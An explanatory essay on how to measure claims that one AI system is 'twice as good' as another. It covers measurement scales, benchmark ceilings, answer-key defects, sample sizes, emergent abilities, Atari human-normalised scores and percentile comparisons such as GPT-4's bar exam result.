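# How to Measure "Twice as Good" in AI Systems That Outperform Humans

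## What a claim of "twice as good" requires

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems use numbers to compare them. Most of these numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Others come from contests between systems, the time skilled people need to do the same work, or expert opinion. Nearly all of these numbers can support the claim that one system is better than another, but few can support a multiple such as "twice as good", and even fewer can once the systems outperform the people whose results were used for comparison.

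Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the announcement of a language model of that name, makes an everyday claim of this kind, that the model has "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro", its predecessor. The claim is based on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of logic puzzles whose patterns are new to the system. The newer model scored 77.1%, and The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the older model's score as 31.1%, so the newer model earned about 2.5 times the marks. But a multiple of reasoning performance requires a scale of reasoning with equal units and a true zero, and a percentage of marks on a puzzle set is not such a scale unless someone shows that it is. The same two scores also give other multiples, since the newer model lost about a third as many marks and had more than seven times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

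### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended as divided as they began. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which supplied the vocabulary for this problem, that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as before. For example, *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a statement about length should hold in both, as "this table is twice as long as that one" does.

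An ordinal scale gives only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. An interval scale has equal units but an arbitrary zero. A temperature of 20 °C looks like twice 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is not twice 50. Equal differences do stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are both 18 degrees. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero, so only the size of the unit is arbitrary. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

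*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) classifies the numbers used in AI research in a similar way, and the AI examples in the table below come from that paper.

| Scale | Changes that do no harm | Examples | What one may say | What one may not say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Hardness of minerals; rank on a leaderboard | B is better than A | B's lead over A is larger than C's lead over D |
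| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius; calendar dates; ability scores from a statistical model of test answers | B's lead over A is twice C's lead over D | B is twice as good as A |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Seconds; kelvin; training time, energy use | B took twice as long as A | (multiples are in order) |

Perrier's examples of ratio scales in AI are training time, energy use and the number of parameters, all of which describe what goes into a system rather than how skilled it is.

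Stevens also gave a quick test for doubtful cases. If one can add a constant to every value and the scale still serves its purpose, it is not a ratio scale. If one can square every value and it still serves its purpose, it is not an interval scale either.

Some human abilities can be measured on a ratio scale. In *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) gives the example of the 100-metre sprint, where a person who takes 20 seconds is roughly half as fast as a professional. Someone twice as good as Usain Bolt would finish in about 5 seconds, but Lewis observes that nobody has an equally clear picture of a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane.

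Statisticians have objected to Stevens's scheme, partly because the type of scale depends on the question as well as on the number. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, describe a reception where the hosts handed out raffle tickets at the door, numbered from 1. The winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket, using it as a label, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Velleman and Wilkinson also ask where percentages belong, since these have a limit at both ends and fit none of Stevens's types well. A benchmark score of 77.1% is a valid count of marks, and a count can double, but as a measure of how well a model reasons, the score can do little more than rank models.

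Velleman and Wilkinson, drawing on the psychologist N. H. Anderson, note that a process can be recorded by its duration or its speed, and that the two give different intervals. Even in the sprint, cutting a time from 20 seconds to 15 and then from 15 to 10 makes two equal steps in seconds, but in metres per second the later step is twice the earlier one. The 20-second and 10-second runners differ by a factor of two on either measure.

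### From the score to the thing one cares about

The sprint works because stopwatch time is very nearly what people mean by "fast". Lewis splits the general case into two steps. The first is from the measurement to the thing measured. On a maths test, for example, we need to know whether the marks reflect how well the pupil answers questions of this sort, or whether a fresh set of similar questions would give a different result. The second is from the thing measured to the thing we care about, which in this example means deciding whether answering such questions well amounts to being good at mathematics.

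Psychologists discuss the latter step as construct validity. A construct is a quantity, such as reasoning ability, that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI two checks that go back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that construct from others (discriminant validity). A mathematics benchmark that ranks models exactly as a vocabulary benchmark does may be measuring something common to both.

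Many AI benchmarks lack this groundwork. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly less than half reported no argument or evidence that they measured it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capability scores, so some of those benchmarks may measure general ability rather than safety. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats as an open question whether a more elaborate measure, the length of task that a model can complete on one organisation's set of tasks, captures ability in software development.

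A loose link between score and ability undermines some claims more than others. Suppose one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. Lewis calls it absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better at mathematics. If the examiner deletes three questions that both pupils answered correctly, the scores become 3 and 1 out of 7, and the first pupil is now "three times as good". If the examiner instead adds ten easy questions that both pupils get right, the scores become 16 and 14 out of 20, and the advantage shrinks to 14%. The pupils' abilities are the same in each case, but adding or removing these questions shifts both scores by the same amount. A ratio scale doesn't allow such shifts, because they change the ratio between the scores.

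The zero point of a score also depends on the test's design. Lewis notes that blind guessing earns 20% on a multiple-choice test with five options. On such a test, a rise from 30% to 40% increases the total marks by a third and doubles the marks above chance.

The first pupil stays ahead in all of these cases. We can conclude that the first pupil is probably better if more ability tends to bring more marks, and a modest positive correlation at each step is enough for that. Working out how many times better requires the exact curve that relates marks to ability. If marks rise with the square root of ability, 6 against 4 means 2.25 times the ability; if they rise with its square, it means 1.22 times. In Lewis's view, both links have to be close to laws before anyone can use them to infer a multiple.

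Even for a claim of "better", Perrier points out that there may be no single ranking to report, because a system may beat a rival on some tasks and lose on others. The assessor then has to say which tasks each system leads on, or justify how the tasks are weighted.

### What fails above human level

When a score is only loosely linked to what it is meant to measure, it can't show that one system is twice as good as another, but it can usually still show which is better. Once systems outperform people, even the ranking can become unreliable, in three unrelated ways.

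Every test has a ceiling, a score beyond which it cannot register improvement. The ceiling is nominally 100%, but in practice it is often lower because some questions have faulty answer keys. Two systems at the ceiling get the same score even if one is much better. Chess programs have reached a similar point. The best ones mostly draw from the usual starting position, so organisers start their games from lopsided positions to find out which program is stronger. Lewis wonders whether this reveals a further part of chess skill or has turned the contest into a different game.

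A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, and a percentile places a system within such a group, called the norm group. Once a system outscores everyone in the group, percentiles can't show how much better its successor is, because both rank at the top. Counting wins against people has a similar problem. The best chess programs would never lose to a human, so their ratio of wins to losses would be infinite, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. The result also depends on who is in the group. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that even large international school surveys such as PISA and TIMSS underrepresent the variation among the world's people, which can inflate a claim of "human-level" performance.

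Finally, the graders may know less than the system they grade. This failure is the hardest to notice because the scores still look normal, whereas a ceiling is visible when scores cluster near 100%. A mathematician who can follow neither of two proofs can still prefer one, perhaps for its clearer prose, and this would not be visible in the scores. Chess avoids the problem because the rules decide who won. Harder questions raise the ceiling, but they also make the grading worse unless a rule or a machine can check the answers.

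### Can capability have a proper scale?

Lewis argues that nobody currently has such a measure, either for AI capability in general or for particular capabilities. He says benchmark scores, contest ratings, fitted indices and task lengths are each related to capability by an unknown curve that roughly preserves order but stretches some regions and compresses others. His argument rests partly on the absurd consequences of assuming otherwise. The length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the time was more than double that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to task length, that one update would have been a greater advance than the entire history of AI before it.

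One may reply that the leap was real and that intuition compresses it, much as the ear compresses loudness. Lewis points out that anyone who accepts this must also say that a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate in mathematics has improved by many orders of magnitude. The disagreement turns on how far we should trust our sense of the size of a gap. Lewis trusts it somewhat. People can see that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, even though they could not put a ratio on it. Such judgements rule out silly scales but are far from enough to establish a multiple. His case seems strong against an unqualified "twice as capable" but much weaker against "twice as many tickets closed per hour". He himself recommends arguing specific questions in specific terms, with economic indicators as the least bad overall summary.

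Lizka Vaintrob, whom Lewis cites, instead distinguishes measures by how meaningful their units are. She thinks most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks whose points have no particular meaning, because the designer's choice of tasks determines how many points a given advance earns. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of 300 mathematics problems, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems required. Such scores can support a rough ranking or mark a milestone. She has fewer concerns about measures with natural units, such as the length of tasks a system completes, how much faster people work with its help, or the profit an agent earns. She places contest ratings and forecasting scores in between, because their units are precise but less closely related to what people care about. Lewis would accept that hours and dollars are real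 units but would still ask how they relate to capability. People who only need to know the hours or dollars don't have to answer that question.

Some researchers are more hopeful and want to build the missing scale, as physicists slowly did for temperature. Early thermometers had limits like those of benchmarks, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people wanted to measure. The liquids also expand unevenly, so a mercury scale and an alcohol scale that agree at two fixed points give different readings between those points. With no true thermometer to check against, investigators compared and improved their instruments, using theory to correct measurements and measurements to correct theory, until thermodynamics supplied a scale that did not depend on any one liquid. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* also starts from agreed reference points. It uses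 AI evaluation researcher José Hernández-Orallo's example of James Watt's horsepower, a single unit for machines as different as a mill and a light bulb.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) applies the idea to scales that rate how much a task demands. Level 0 means no demand, and level 6 is meant to demand twice as much as level 3. Doubling the level is supposed to halve the logarithm of the odds of success, so a system with an 88% chance of success at level 3 would have about a 73% chance at level 6. This rule can hold over only part of the scale, because repeated halving never brings the chance below 50%. The paper also appeals to the custom of treating ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. Stevens required more than custom. He required an operation that establishes when two ratios are equal, and he thought such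 operations were possible even for sensations. He cited the sone scale of loudness, for which listeners had directly judged how many times louder one tone was than another.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) offers a better kind of evidence. It rates the difficulty of number and letter sequences by how hard they are for a reference model to describe. If the scale has a true zero, changing the reference model should change only the unit, as between kelvin and rankine (the absolute scale with Fahrenheit-sized degrees). If an offset appears, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, the scale is an interval scale at best. As a side check, the paper compares the abilities of twelve language models under two reference models. To pass, the line fitted to the two sets of abilities has to run through zero. A high correlation would not be enough, because an offset doesn't change a correlation.

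Measuring AI has some advantages over early thermometry, as Lewis acknowledges, because researchers can reset a model and test it again, and it does not tire. But thermometer liquids all expanded almost linearly with temperature, whereas measures of AI progress follow curves of different shapes. AI also has few fixed points as dependable as the freezing and boiling points of water. A ratio scale of capability is still a research programme, so assessors cannot yet rely on one.

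### Naming what has doubled

An assessor can start without waiting for that programme by writing down what is supposed to have doubled, on which tasks and under which conditions, and which decision depends on it. Google's claim then becomes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 2.5 times as high as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. That is true and checkable, but it leaves open who needs to know it.

The right quantity to measure depends on the decision. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with scientific discovery. A manufacturer deciding whether an autopilot may fly unsupervised cares about failures. Raising the share of correct control inputs from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score, but it removes nine in ten failures. A mathematics institute choosing a system for unsolved problems cares about successes. If it can check proofs easily, failed attempts matter little, and a system that solves two open problems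 in a hundred is about twice as valuable to it as one that solves a single problem of the same importance, even though the failure rate falls only from 99% to 98%.

A software company renewing a subscription pays for finished work, so the quantity that matters to it is the money and staff time that go into each change it accepts, including the time its engineers spend checking and repairing what the system wrote. To learn whether that has halved, the company has to time its own staff on comparable jobs with both systems. Benchmark scores can help it decide which systems to try.

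## Doubling a test score, halving the errors, doubling the odds

Most benchmark scores are percentages with a maximum of 100%, so those above 50% cannot double. A system that scores 60% may have a successor that is better in every way users care about, but the successor cannot score twice as high. Above 50%, a claim of "twice as good" needs another measure, usually the share of wrong answers or the odds of a right one.

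### Three ratios from one pair of scores

Suppose an older system scores 90% on a test and its successor scores 95%. The score has grown by a factor of 95/90, or 1.06. The share of wrong answers has halved, from 10% to 5%. The odds of a correct answer have risen from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of scores.

| Rise in score | Score multiplied by | Errors divided by | Odds multiplied by |
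|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 2.00 | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| 40% to 60% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 90% to 95% | 1.06 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 98% to 99% | 1.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The odds multiple is always the product of the other two multiples, so it is the largest of the three whenever the newer system is better. A seller therefore has a reason to prefer it.

As with the autopilot and the mathematics institute, the right ratio depends on whether failures have consequences. If a help desk receives 1,000 tickets and a failed attempt does no harm, output is proportional to the raw score, so the newer system closes 950 tickets instead of 900, or about 6% more. If staff have to repair every wrong answer, the number of errors matters, and it falls from 100 to 50. Many buyers care about both and can put prices on them, and the multiple then depends on those prices. If each closed ticket earns $2 and each wrong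 answer loses $10, the older system nets $800 and the newer one $1,400, which is 1.75 times as much.

Odds are useful for comparing gains in different parts of the range, because they have no upper limit and treat success and failure symmetrically. Analysts usually use the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, so that every doubling of the odds is an equal step. Some evidence suggests that this makes gains easier to compare. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw points, the gaps between models were about 31% wider on the harder exam. In log-odds, they were almost the same on both, with a slope of 0.98. With only six models, that slope is uncertain (95% interval 0.79 to 1.16), and another common transformation, the probit, did about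 as well. Costa concludes that analysts must state which scale they use, but does not claim that log-odds are the correct one.

The choice also affects how large an advantage expensive systems appear to have. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model in which an answer consists of *T* tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time) and is correct only if every token is. If the model's average loss per token, a measure of its prediction error, is *L*, then

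accuracy = e^(−*LT*), and the error rate is about *LT* when errors are rare.

Halving the errors requires halving the loss. Under a published scaling law for language models, that takes roughly 90 times as much training compute if nothing else improves. If the older system already scores 98% on a test, halving its errors raises the score by only one point, to 99%.

Whether the point is worth the money depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks the system's work at fixed intervals and wants each stretch to be correct. Her success rate cannot exceed 100%, so as systems improve, she notices less and less difference between a costly one and a cheap one. The other wants the longest task that the system can finish at a tolerable error rate. In the formula above, each halving of *L* allows *T* to double at the same accuracy, so the longest task he can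 assign also doubles. The formula wrongly treats tokens as independent, but the engineers' disagreement doesn't depend on that.

### Scores with no upper limit

Points in a video game can double indefinitely, and for several years researchers used them to measure AI. This is now mostly history, but it is the best-documented case of multiples above human level. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, into a test for general-purpose game-playing programs. Each game counts points differently, so Mnih and colleagues introduced the human-normalised score in 2015:

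human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is a human tester's score. If random play earns 100 points, the tester 1,100 and the agent 2,100, the agent's normalised score is 200%, meaning that its lead over random play, in points, is twice the tester's.

An agent that doubles its score doesn't necessarily play twice as well. In some easy games, such as Atlantis and Enduro, good agents never lose, so their points grow with the time allowed. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that an agent in such a game scores six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Some papers used the 5-minute limit and others used the 30-minute limit.

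The choice of human reference mattered even more. Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median normalised score of 200% across the games and a mean of 800%. Toromanoff and colleagues replaced the scores of the usual testers, whom they describe as beginners, with human world records for 58 of the games. Rainbow's median fell to 4.2% and its mean to 24.1%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. On the usual scale, the record holders would have had a median of about 4,400%.

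Rainbow's 30-minute time limit seems to explain little of its gap with the record holders, who played for hours. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and then removed the time limit, its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

The best-known success came a year later, when *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the usual human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. The paper acknowledged that this baseline may underestimate what people can do. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) judged the agents of the time far from superhuman measured against world records. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its human scores from the Agent57 paper and treats any score above 100% as superhuman.

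The dispute over the human reference does not affect a comparison between two agents on a single game. Dividing one normalised score by the other cancels the human term and leaves the ratio of the agents' leads over random play, so an agent at 400% has twice the lead of one at 200%, whoever the human tester was. The human score does matter when averaging scores over games, because a low human score in one game inflates every agent's result there and gives that game more weight.

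That is also why Rainbow's mean was four times its median. For example, an agent with normalised scores of 0%, 50%, 100%, 150%, 250%, 300%, 550% and 5,000% in eight games would have a median of 200% and a mean of 800%, with more than three-quarters of the total coming from the last game. Doubling its score in that game alone would raise the mean to 1,425% and leave the median unchanged. The median would also stay the same if the agent scored zero in its three worst games.

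*The Reactor* (2017) described both faults at the time: the mean favours games that computers are good at and people are bad at, while the median ignores progress on very hard games. Agents' performance did vary this much between games. According to Badia and colleagues, two of Agent57's strongest predecessors beat the baseline on 51 and 52 of the 57 games, sometimes with more than ten times the human score, but often learned nothing in the rest.

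Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. They also showed that the median was so noisy that, on a set of 26 games, they needed about 25 training runs to confirm a 25% improvement in it and about 100 to confirm a 10% improvement. Most papers reported three to ten runs. The interquartile mean needs fewer runs than the median, but *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that it can discard whole games rather than unlucky runs. That paper divides the same 26 games into 13 that favour the agent and 13 that favour people, and no average shows this split. A claim of doubling on such a set should include the ratio for each game and the number of games in which it reaches two.

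### Wrong answers in the answer key

Most tests of language models have a top mark, and when scores get close to it, people tend to claim that errors have halved. This claim is very sensitive to mistakes in the test. Suppose that 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, so a system loses those marks when it answers correctly. If the older system truly fails on 2% of questions and the newer one on 1%, their measured error rates will be about 5% and 4%, and errors will appear to have fallen by a fifth when they actually halved.

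Subtracting 3% from both figures gives the true error rates only if the assessor knows the defect rate almost exactly. If the defect rate were 2%, the same observations would imply true error rates of 3% and 2%, an improvement by a factor of 1.5. If it were 3.5%, they would imply 1.5% and 0.5%, a factor of three.

Real defect rates are often much higher than 3%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. He adds that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise.

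FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which records the correction of 12 June 2026. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. These totals include the hardest tier, where it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

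Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar. If so, the faulty test was good enough to rank the systems, but not to measure how many times fewer errors one made than another.

OpenAI audited two benchmarks that ask models to fix or extend real software. A model passes a task if its code passes tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the older benchmark, which has 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found material defects in 59.4% of them. One task's hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned.

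About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are defective. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had just risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which reduced observed errors by about a quarter. But on this assumption, failures on sound tasks would have fallen by more than two-thirds, from 8.7% of the benchmark to 2.7%.

OpenAI's other findings rule out this correction. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one it used remembered details of later software releases. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions from memory. Some points therefore came from defective tasks, and the number of failures on sound tasks is unknown. The audit also started from tasks that a model had struggled with, so it was unlikely to find tests that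 were too lenient.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), and engineers classified 249 as broken (34.1%). Leading models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower count, a system that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score only 72.6%, so at least 7 of those 80 points come from broken tasks. The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix would pass. Because broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them, subtracting a fixed number of points from each score can't correct the ratio between two systems. The assessor has to remove or correct the broken tasks and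 score both systems again.

### How many questions a halving requires

Even with a perfect key, chance can hide a halving or produce one. The standard calculation asks how many questions each system must answer for a test at the 5% significance level to detect the difference 80% of the time (its power). To distinguish error rates of 2% and 1%, with a separate random sample of questions for each system, it gives

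*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 questions per system.

The closer the systems are to perfection, the more questions this takes. Distinguishing a 10% error rate from 5% takes about 430 questions, and distinguishing 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 23,500. With the faulty key described above, which has a 3% defect rate, the assessor has to distinguish 5% from 4%. That takes about 6,700 questions, nearly three times as many as with a correct key.

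On 2,300 questions, the older system should make about 46 errors and the newer one about 23. The 95% interval for the ratio of the older system's error rate to the newer one's then runs from about 1.2 to 3.3, which is enough to show that the newer system makes fewer errors, but not that it makes half as many.

Giving both systems the same questions can reduce the number needed, because only the questions on which their results differ provide information. In the best case, where the newer system fails only on questions that the older one also fails, about 800 questions are enough. If the two systems fail independently, sharing questions doesn't reduce the number needed. Groups of near-identical questions increase it, since ten variants of one problem provide far less information than ten separate problems.

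Few demanding benchmarks have enough tasks to reliably measure a halving of an already low error rate. On 500 tasks, a drop from 2% to 1% is a drop from ten failures to five. The top tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points, and an error rate of 2% would be less than one problem.

### When the scoring rule creates a jump

The scoring rule can also make steady progress look sudden. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replies that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

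A sum with a five-digit answer illustrates their argument. Suppose each new model halves the chance of getting a digit wrong, and errors in different digits are independent. One examiner gives a mark only if all five digits are right, while another counts the wrong digits.

| Chance of error per digit | Average number of wrong digits | All five digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 | 8% |
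| 20% | 1 | 33% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 77% |

The wrong digits halve at every step, but the all-or-nothing score first grows by a factor of about 240, then by 4.2, 1.8 and 1.3. Someone who looked only at this score would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly and that progress then slowed.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family of models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing marking, scores on the longer answers showed the familiar sudden jump as the models grew. When they marked the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions, because a test of 100 questions is too small to measure a success rate of one in a thousand, and found that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the arithmetic, scored above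 chance. In a large collection of other tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two marking rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

Later work has narrowed this conclusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at intermediate stages of training. Performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain level, and this turning point remained when the researchers scored the probability the model gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong.

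*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models that learned addition from different random starting points and were then tested on longer sums. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure based on each model's worst token. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that altering a few of a model's attention heads (components that select which earlier words to use) could bring out an ability before training would have produced it; a scoring rule cannot explain that effect.

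Critics have also questioned how Schaeffer and colleagues identified leaps in published results. They used a measure that divides the full range of results by the typical step between one model and the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, which gives 8.5, too low to count as emergent despite the leap from 20% to 90%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all.

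If a score suddenly doubles or triples, an assessor can mark the same outputs again with partial credit. If the jump disappears, it came from the marking rule. The original multiple may still be the right number to report, because some tasks need a fully correct answer. An accountant, for example, can't use a five-digit total with one wrong digit.

### What ten points are worth

The mix of questions changed the ratio between the two pupils' maths marks, and it can change the error and odds ratios too. Suppose a 100-question test has easy questions that systems A and B can both solve, medium ones that only B can solve, and hard ones that neither can. With 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard questions, A scores 20% and B scores 80%. With 60 easy, 10 medium and 30 hard questions, A scores 60% and B scores 70%.

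| Test | A | B | Score multiplied by | Errors divided by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many middling questions | 20% | 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Few middling questions | 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

Both rows compare the same systems, yet every ratio changes, and the odds ratio changes most. The fewer questions a test has whose difficulty falls between the two systems' levels, the larger the advance a ten-point gain represents.

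As in Vaintrob's example of the 60 newly solved problems, outsiders usually can't tell which case they are looking at, particularly when the questions are secret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* considers a hypothetical rise from 30% to 60% on FrontierMath, which could mean one school year's progress in mathematics that requires proofs or a leap to the level of a researcher. According to the essay, there is no way to tell which without trying the model on other problems.

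Reporting results separately for easy and hard questions helps, as long as the labels reflect what is hard for machines. According to the essay, many FrontierMath problems may be difficult for people but need few new ideas, which would make them easier for a model than their labels suggest. Statistical models can instead estimate difficulty from which systems solve which questions. A buyer who has only the two scores can ask the developer for the list of newly solved tasks and check how many resemble the buyer's own work.

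## Percentiles, ranks and standard deviations against people

Adding ten easy questions that everyone answers correctly to a test changes the ratio between two pupils' marks, but not their ranks in the class. Comparing AI systems with people therefore avoids this problem with test scores, and it gives results that outsiders can easily picture, such as "better than 90% of lawyers". But the result depends on which people the assessor chooses, and the method has to be extended once a system beats all of them.

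### What a percentile shift is worth

A system's percentile is the percentage of the norm group that it outscores. Equal shifts in percentile are not equal gains, because scores in most large groups cluster near the middle. A small improvement there moves a system past many people, while the same improvement near the top moves it past very few.

Analysts usually model people's scores with a normal distribution, or bell curve, and measure distances along it in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of spread. A score one SD above the mean is higher than about 84% of people's scores. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 0.25 SD, while moving from the 89th to the 99th takes about 1.1 SD, more than four times as much.

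| Shift in percentile | Gain in SDs | Share of people still ahead divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 50th to 60th | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 80th to 90th | 0.44 | 2 |
| 89th to 99th | 1.10 | 11 |
| 99th to 99.9th | 0.76 | 10 |

Exam results for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, show that a smaller gain in percentile points can be a larger gain in SDs. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports that GPT-4 gained 40 percentile points over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and 36 points on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate study. Ryan Greenblatt converted results on the same exams to SDs in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and got gains of 1.2 SD for the LSAT and 1.4 SD for the GRE. His figures are for a version of GPT-4 that could not read images,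 so the two sets may not match exactly.

A percentile above 50 cannot double, but the share of people ahead of a system can halve, as it does when the system moves from the 90th percentile to the 95th. Each successive halving takes a smaller gain in standard deviations (SDs). Moving from the 50th percentile to the 75th takes 0.67 SD, from the 90th to the 95th takes 0.36 SD, and from the 99th to the 99.5th takes 0.25 SD.

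SDs don't support multiples either. They form an interval scale at best, because their zero is just the group's average. For example, IQ scores have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so IQs of 115 and 130 are one and two SDs above the mean. The second score is twice the first in SDs but only 13% higher in IQ points.

### The bar exam and the choice of norm group

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The claim is old, but it still shows how much the norm group matters. Martínez looked for the source of the percentile and found none in OpenAI's technical report. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. But a chart from the February 2019 sitting in Illinois put a score of 300, two or three points above GPT-4's, at the 90th percentile.

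Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July, and repeaters score much lower than first-timers. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. On a chart for a July sitting, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile. About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeaters, so Martínez used national data to estimate how first-timers score, assuming their scores follow a normal distribution. He then narrowed the group to those who passed, since candidates who fail do not become lawyers.

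| Norm group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | 69th | 15th |

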